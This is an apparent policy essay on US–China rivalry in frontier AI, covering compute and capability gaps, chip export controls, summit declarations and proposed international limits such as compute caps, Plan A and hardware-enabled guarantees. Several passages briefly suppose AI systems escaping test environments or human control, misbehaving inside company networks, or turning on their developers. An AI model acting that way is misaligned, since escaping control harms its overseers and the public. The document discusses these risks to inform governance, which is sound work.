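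New proposals in Congress will further test both companies' support for limits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei asked for something similar, but with evaluators independent of government. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, so Anthropic could support such a bill's limits on capability growth but oppose its liability rules.

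Mowshowitz lists three existing bills among Amodei's requests, all concerning China: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. They would tighten controls on exports of advanced chips or the equipment for making them. Nvidia could lose sales and Chinese developers could lose chips, while Anthropic would give up little and face weaker foreign competition. Of Amodei's requests, these best fit the charge of self-interest. But he was already arguing for strict export controls in January 2025, when OpenAI was still widely seen as the leading company. His position on China has therefore tracked America's lead over China more closely than Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

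## Where governments stand on limits to frontier AI

Amodei's plan would have American companies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese rivals. By late 2026, estimates of that lead were small when measured in months but very large when measured in compute.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested individual Chinese models since then. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with those of frontier models.

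| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June 2026, and its American equal of December 2025 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Open and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models on hacking (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

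Other sources give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put it at 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. These figures are hard to interpret because a few points can represent most of a year's progress on one test and almost none on another.

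The gap also depends on the task. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the two government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, whereas the best models did so in about 20. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one try out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best American models. A government that worries about losing customers to China will therefore see a smaller gap than one that worries about cyberattacks.

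### The gap in compute

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts that at about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site, although Horinger has about 18 per cent as much electrical power for its equipment. Huawei's chips evidently do much less computing per megawatt.

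The difference in chip production is larger still. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and to get nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together would give it roughly 200 times Huawei's output. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much computing power overall.

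The compute gap between individual US and Chinese developers is smaller, partly because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Even so, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

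A developer with much less compute than the leader can be only a short time behind, because methods improve quickly. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every four months (an invented rate). A developer with an eighth of the leader's compute would then reach each level a year later. Chinese developers can shorten the delay by reading published research and using distillation to learn from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation is spreading and could undercut the controls on chips.

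Tests of a single model also miss many of the advantages of having more compute. A company with ten times the chips can serve more customers, try more experiments and run more AI agents on its own research. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, the difference in compute could later increase the number of months by which one country trails another. Compute is therefore probably a better guide to each country's future rank than test performance, which measures its present rank.

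### What the United States has signed and refused

Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, each ending in a declaration that binds nobody.

| Text | United States | China | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed |
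| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul statement came closest to a limit on frontier AI, because its signatories agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The New Delhi text was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States signed it, but at the same summit Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. That month the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, even though the panel can only write reports.

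In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Besides the SAFE AI Act, Transformer describes two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

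### Chip controls as a limit on others

The United States has been much more willing to limit what China can obtain. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the naval ratio of 1922, these controls need only the cooperation of the few countries that make the chips and the machines for producing them. They preserve the US lead without restricting the country's own access to chips.

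US policy on selling AI chips to China has wavered. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again a few months later. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that controls would only help Huawei, by leaving the Chinese market to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up anyway. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

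The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing abroad. At 12 months, Moonshot's best model would be three months further behind the frontier on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before, because each would go longer before being replaced. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds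 that Z.ai has delayed its flagship, GLM-5.5.

Both reports appeared a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of a delay by itself, unless data centres had started turning Chinese customers away beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic were also making distillation harder at the time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* blames both pressures. Moonshot's figure is a forecast from unnamed sources that assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened.

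The longer record is also hard to interpret. Chinese models did not fall steadily further behind in the first three years of controls, and the best open models have narrowed the gap in hacking. But Chinese models might have caught up completely without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have made compute scarcer in China, but their effect on performance so far seems modest.

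### What China proposes

China's proposals are mainly about who may take part in AI. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says all countries have an equal right to develop the technology and opposes barriers that hold some back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The Chinese government condemns the American chip controls as an abuse of national security. It has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States allowed, presumably to build up domestic suppliers.

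| Chinese position | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| End chip export controls | Erases much of the lead in compute |
| Share technology and training with poorer countries | Little effect on the frontier; wins users for Chinese models |
| Keep releasing open-weight models | Reduces what American companies can earn from their lead |
| Give the UN the central role in governing AI | None, unless the UN adopts binding rules |
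| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | None |

None of these would cap the training of frontier models. In 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons, it demanded that the United States give up its bombs. China, by contrast, asks the United States to stop restricting Chinese AI development but doesn't ask it to restrict American development.

China's domestic rules are stricter than American federal law in one respect. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer the public a generative model that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the model first. The main purpose is to control the content that models produce. The rules apply to services offered to the public and do not limit how powerful a model companies can train.

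Open-weight models help Chinese industry as well as China's reputation. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. The strategy would also make a later limit harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

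In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically on AI, but announced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new talks on AI safety.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip controls, and Beijing did not answer immediately (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then held a two-day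 summit in Washington, which ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Within days the two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a round of talks in November and a channel for AI-related communication. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relays the news from Reuters. The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

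Nothing in the September announcements limits what either country may build. An alert channel doesn't change which country is ahead, so leader and follower can both accept one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race. Easing chip controls would narrow the gap, because China would gain roughly what the United States gave up. The former American officials whom Chow quotes also see the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses, which the United States can do without admitting inspectors.

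### Governments without a leading developer

The European Union has the most demanding law on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue since August 2026. Most of the affected companies are American, and they must comply if they want European customers, much as makers of cluster munitions had to consider foreign buyers and investors.

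The EU's AI Act looks like a follower's attempt to restrain the leaders, but EU members also disagreed about it according to their relative capability. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies then hoping to compete at the frontier, while countries with no such company had less to protect.

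Britain organised the Bletchley summit and founded the first government institute for testing frontier models. In 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, but then delayed the bill. At the Paris summit it refused to sign the joint statement, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. British capability had barely changed, but the government had a new reason to stay close to Washington. It denied that this was why it refused to sign.

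India, which hosted the 2026 summit, decided in its November 2025 guidelines that it did not need a separate AI law for now. It has put more effort into subsidising compute for its own developers. Many poorer countries have similar priorities. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. In the General Assembly that year, these countries supported an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on access to the technology, both adopted without a vote. They later backed the scientific panel. Most of them want a ban on autonomous weapons, but they have not campaigned for a cap on frontier models, which they may hope to benefit from.

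### How well rank predicts these positions

The United States has been less willing to sign declarations on AI since 2025 than it was in 2023 and 2024. The change of president explains this shift better than the American lead in AI does. The American record since 2025 fits the claim that leaders in a technology resist restrictions on it, but that claim also implies that a leader resists more firmly the wider its lead, and the American lead was probably at least as wide in 2023 and 2024.

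The two presidents differed less over limits with practical consequences. Biden introduced the chip controls and tightened them repeatedly. Trump loosened some and then closed the route through foreign data centres. Neither accepted an international limit that would have slowed American companies. Maurer's account of arms control for "advantage" predicts this continuity, and America's rank in AI does explain it.

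China has not asked for a cap on frontier AI, which fits poorly with the simple claim that a follower should want to hold the leader back. It may expect to catch up, or suspect that any cap the Americans would accept would keep it in second place. Its leaders may also see less to fear. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence. A government with that view has little reason to give up growth as a precaution against superintelligence. Nobody has offered China an equal cap set high enough to let it catch up, but its response to such an offer would help distinguish between these explanations.

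The same Trump administration that had rejected global governance proposed incident alerts in September 2026, so a change of government can't explain the shift. By then, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) had reported that the US and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about the dangers, just as China was closing the gap. Fear of an accident and fear of losing the lead could each have prompted the offer. The release of Kimi K3 can't explain the original decision to talk, because Trump and Xi agreed to it two months earlier. Greater concern about risk has so far led the two governments to talk and to plan an alert system, while the United States has kept tightening the controls that protect its lead.

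## Which frontier AI limits could survive without the leaders

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on developing it. A limit adopted soon would therefore have to work without one or both of them, and one that both accepted later could still break down. Four situations need separate treatment:

- One leading state declines, and the other has to decide whether to restrain itself alone.
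- Both decline, which leaves members that have no developer at the frontier.
- A member defects in secret while the others keep obeying.
- A member withdraws openly, and the others have to decide how to respond.

### Treaties without an enforcer

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or obey it. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) therefore studies treaties whose members do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating. Threats to punish cheating can help sustain such a treaty, but only if the other members would carry them out, and punishment usually hurts them too.

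*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows how much this restricts cooperation. In the model, each country chooses whether to cooperate, for example by cutting pollution. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets −c + dz, and each of the others gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, d is what a cooperating country gains from each country that cooperates, and b is what a non-cooperating country gains from each. The table below assumes five countries with b = d = 3. The first row is Barrett's example, and the other rows apply the same formulas to higher costs.

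| Cost of cooperating | Countries that join | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all five joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | No outsiders | 1 |

When the cost is 4, two countries join. If one of them left, the other would get −1 by cooperating alone and would stop, so the country that left would fall from 2 to 0. A third country stays out because it gets 6 outside and would get 5 inside. All five join only when they gain the least from cooperating.

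A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until the necessary number of countries have ratified it. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) explains why countries accept such clauses even though each would prefer to leave the effort to others. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested the clauses in economic experiments and found them highly effective. A cap on AI training could be written to take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, so neither would have to fear obeying alone. But either could then block the cap by not ratifying it, as several countries have done with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

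In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation but three sometimes can't, which is encouraging for a deal between the two states closest to the frontier. However, the model assumes that countries see each other's choices and face the same decision repeatedly. A state that cheated its way to a decisive lead in AI might never face that decision again, and its rival's threat to stop cooperating would come too late.

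In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. This holds for breaches that others can see, but a hidden training run could do more damage than an open withdrawal because the other members would keep restraining themselves.

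The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals kept countries in by restricting trade with those outside. Barrett thinks the threat of restrictions was credible mainly because members had their own reason to impose them, since production would otherwise have moved to countries that hadn't joined. When Russia seemed likely to break the rules, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade too, and the threat worked. A limit on AI might work the same way by restricting access to chips or customers.

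Ozone protection also differs from frontier AI in how much each country's restraint achieves. Every country that cuts its emissions protects the ozone layer a little, and if ten countries stop using a cruel weapon, their enemies are better off even if an eleventh country keeps using it. But if ten developers refrain from building a system that could escape human control and an eleventh builds it, all eleven face the danger. One refusal can therefore destroy most of the benefit of limiting such systems. The state that refuses also puts itself at risk, though, so it has a selfish reason to join if it believes the danger is real.

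### Four questions about a limit

These differences suggest four questions. Does the limit still help if only some countries obey it? Can members deny outsiders an input or market they need? Can members detect a breach in time to respond? Can the leader obey and still keep its lead?

A limit that helps even with few members can survive some refusals to join. If the members control something essential, other states have a reason to join and stay. Detecting violations early protects against members secretly breaking the limit. A leader that can keep its lead under the limit has less reason to refuse to join or to withdraw.

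| Limit | Helps if only some obey? | Can members deny outsiders something essential? | Is a breach visible in time? | Does the leader keep its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on some autonomous weapons | Partly | Hardly | Rarely | If the ban is narrow |
| Cap on training compute | Little | Chips, if the United States joins | Probably, for large training runs | Not for long |
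| Agreed pause or slower pace | Little | Chips, if the United States joins | Uncertain | Only if followers slow down too |
| Conditions on access to a large market | Yes | Customers | Partly | Mostly |
| Safety testing and incident reporting | Yes | Little | Partly | Yes |

### Limits that work with few members

A government has its own reasons to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, because a faulty program could start a war that destroyed the country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that several states have given assurances that they will do so, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet "dead hand" system, meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership, is a precedent for automation, and weaker states that are falling further behind might want something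 similar.

A state whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive a surprise attack can give people time to decide how to respond. It can promise to keep humans in control even if a weaker rival refuses, and it gives up little by keeping that promise. Outsiders could hardly verify that it was doing so, because they would need access to some of the state's most secret software. The difficulty of verification matters less for a state that keeps people in control for its own safety than for a frightened state that thinks it would have only minutes to respond.

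A ban on autonomous weapons would protect people from the forces of states that joined it. But the landmine and cluster munitions treaties mostly influenced non-members that depended on members or had other weapons for the same purpose, and neither condition is likely to hold in a major drone war. Members would also find some rules hard to obey. Scharre and Lamberth describe how states tried to limit the use of submarines and bombing in the early twentieth century, but abandoned their initial restraint when the limits proved impractical in war. A rule that a person must approve every target could fail in the same way once jamming cut the link between drones and their operators. A ban on weapons that nobody can switch off would be easier to obey, but armies want few such weapons.

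The European Union doesn't need American or Chinese consent to set conditions on the models that companies sell in Europe. Its power depends on the European market being worth more to companies than the conditions cost them. To use invented figures, a company earning $10 billion in Europe would probably accept $100 million in testing costs, but not a pause expected to cost it $20 billion. By Barrett's reasoning, the threat to exclude a model also has to be credible, and it becomes less credible as European businesses rely more on American AI. A developer could also follow the rules for products and still keep a stronger system for its own research. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so such conditions can't stop a race between governments, even if they make companies test what they sell.

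Safety testing and incident reporting can start in one company or country. If a developer reports how its model escaped from a test environment, others can fix the same weakness even if their governments have signed no agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. It also wants the US government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability. It looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks proved small and that would not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.

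A company can comply with such rules without slowing down, so they would not prevent a dangerous race. It could also leave out incidents that nobody else noticed. Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, a model's misbehavior within a company's own network may have no outside victim.

### The compute cap of Scher and colleagues

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter limit under an agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could not train even that model again, though they could still use the models they already had.

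Governments would locate existing AI chips through sales records, intelligence, power use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The cap alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor such research, partly by interviewing researchers,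 because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

They are pessimistic about a version with fewer members. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against that developer's country. If these failed, members could take more forceful steps to disrupt the work, which would make the limit more effective but might start a war.

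If both leaders refused a cap, smaller countries could in theory put strong pressure on them by restricting supplies of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the Netherlands relies on NATO, so neither is likely to restrict supplies to the United States.

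Members could also offer benefits to outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI technology and resources could attract states not at the frontier. This may help persuade non-contenders to join, since they would get access to AI and give up little in return. Barrett is generally sceptical of payments, because a treaty that relies on them still needs a way to make rich countries pay.

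The United States might get little in return for giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would sacrifice this lead, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions if political support grows.

### Plan A and the decision to let others catch up

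In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The project's *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit.

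Plan A would let AI progress continue under a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in an interview that developers should publish their research and that other companies and countries should catch up with the frontier (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

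The plan would therefore deliberately erase the American lead. Alexander thinks China might accept because it would prefer an enforced tie to losing. It is harder to see why the United States would agree. Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens its owner more than nuclear weapons do, because a superintelligent system could turn on its developers or help a president or company take power at home. That is a reason to give up the lead, but not for someone who thinks developers can control their systems.

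Secret defection seems less worrying in the scenario than it might in a looser agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It puts such a project's chance of success below 10 per cent. A commenter on its blog objected that China would still gain from signing and cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get most of that gain without cheating, so the objection is more relevant to whether the United States would sign than to whether China would comply.

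A more serious problem is that someone might discover a much more efficient way to build AI. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could then run powerful systems on hidden chips. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing progress in algorithms and relying more on growth in compute. The extra compute makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because both countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before.

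Kokotajlo proposes that if the agreement breaks down, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed. However, a government that wants to resume racing has a strong incentive to protect its data centres, so the proposal would need either a mechanism inside them that their owner could not disable or an attack from outside.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to the interview summary. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent, and that they see about a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast,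 but it doesn't show that the inspections would fail if governments agreed to them.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Special hardware could reduce the need for inspectors to see how a company builds its models. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small additional processor that sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. It could either report what the chip had done, which would leave governments to decide how to respond to a violation, or prevent the chip from doing prohibited work.

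Both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could design its own version of the additional processor, and the chip would lock if the two versions disagreed. They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 100 devices, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling would therefore be better at catching preparations for a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of an existing model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

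The same hardware could discourage open withdrawal. Finke mentions proposals in which members of an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so each could stop the others' development by withholding its key. But a government would hesitate to run its hospitals or armed forces on chips that a rival could switch off. The hardware can't bind a state that never joins, because that state can use chips without it. Members would also have to find and register the many existing chips that lack it.

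### Exit terms and the four-month notice

Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last five years. During that period, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

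The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just bought enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site was 12 months. Members that gave notice when building began could therefore resume larger training runs by the time the outsider was ready. Finke notes that the right period would change if construction became faster or members found a way to stop outsiders from getting the chips.

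Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. The nuclear ban treaty requires 12 months. A longer period would give the remaining members more time to prepare for a member's departure, but it would also leave every member more exposed if an outsider advanced quickly. Four months would give little warning if the departing state had already built its data centres, because Finke's cap restricts training but not construction.

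If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, states usually can't leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the other parties consent or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. But that rule may not keep a determined state in. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, even though many governments still don't recognise its 2003 withdrawal from the NPT.

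### What would remain

| Limit | One leading state declines | Both decline | A member defects in secret | A member withdraws openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | The other still reduces its own risk of accidental war | Remaining nuclear states can do the same | The risk rises, but the others have little reason to copy it | The others can continue, unless they fear a faster attack |
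| Ban on some autonomous weapons | Protection from members' weapons | The same, with little effect on wars between major powers | The rule lasts until fighting exposes the breach | Threatened neighbours may also leave |
| Cap on training compute | A delay of months | Almost nothing, unless chip suppliers act | The cap holds if hidden projects stay small | It holds only if the others can cut off the supply of chips |
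| Agreed pause or slower pace | A delay no longer than the leader's lead, if the follower declines | Nothing at the frontier | The cheat gains until the others notice | The others probably resume racing |
| Conditions on access to a large market | Rules for companies that sell there | The same | Fines, if regulators discover the breach | The remaining market keeps its rules but has less influence |
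| Safety testing and incident reporting | Safer models in member countries, and reports that outsiders can use | Tests of foreign models that companies sell there | Missing reports, while the others remain useful | The loss of that country's tests and reports |

An agreed pause is the least robust of the six limits. In Gan's main example, cooperation between two countries fails after about 19 months, even with monitoring. Plan A's longer timetable depends on tracking nearly all chips and keeping the two countries level in capability, which would require a far more ambitious agreement than a promise to stop.

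If the leading state had time to spare, it could slow down for a while even if the follower refused to. If the leader refused, the follower would fall further behind by slowing down and would do little to reduce the danger at the frontier. A rule on what companies may sell in Europe, by contrast, can apply to both countries' products without either's agreement.

### Would outsiders simply take the lead?

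Critics argue that partial limits restrain careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. This objection is strong against a compute cap or a pause that lasts longer than the leader's head start. It is much weaker against testing and incident reporting, which a leader can adopt with little disadvantage, and it hardly applies to human control of nuclear weapons.

Followers may also depend on the leader for some of their speed, as in Gan's model. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress draws so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, a leader can wait somewhat longer than its present lead suggests. But nobody has measured how quickly Chinese developers would advance if American companies stopped, and Scher and colleagues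 expect them to catch up in about six months.

A government could also slow only the riskiest work. The Institute for Progress suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to products for customers. A leading company could then keep earning money and improving its services, although an unrestrained rival might still overtake it in the capability the threshold was meant to control.

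### Would leaders ever accept a binding limit?

Leading states have accepted binding limits before, as in the INF and ABM treaties. A more careful version of the objection is that states accept only limits that require little of them. Barrett discusses this argument as one explanation for why governments comply with treaties so often. They may sign few that they would be tempted to break.

That version fits frontier AI well at present, since the declarations and talks that the leading powers have agreed to require them to give up little. The United States also has no obvious substitute for its lead in AI, unlike most leaders that gave up an advantage in earlier treaties. It is therefore unlikely to accept an equal compute cap as long as its officials see AI mainly as a source of power.

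The danger to the leader itself, which Kokotajlo emphasises, could change this. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader will give up its lead to avoid losing control of its AI if it thinks that would be about twice as bad as defeat. Weapons treaties provide few tests of this prediction, because few weapons posed a comparable danger to their owners. A leading state would give stronger evidence of a change in attitude if it accepted a real disadvantage, for example by opening one of its frontier data centres to a rival's inspectors. The Institute for Progress has proposed that American companies and CAISI build a fully verifiable data centre, which would let governments test such inspections before an agreement depended on them.
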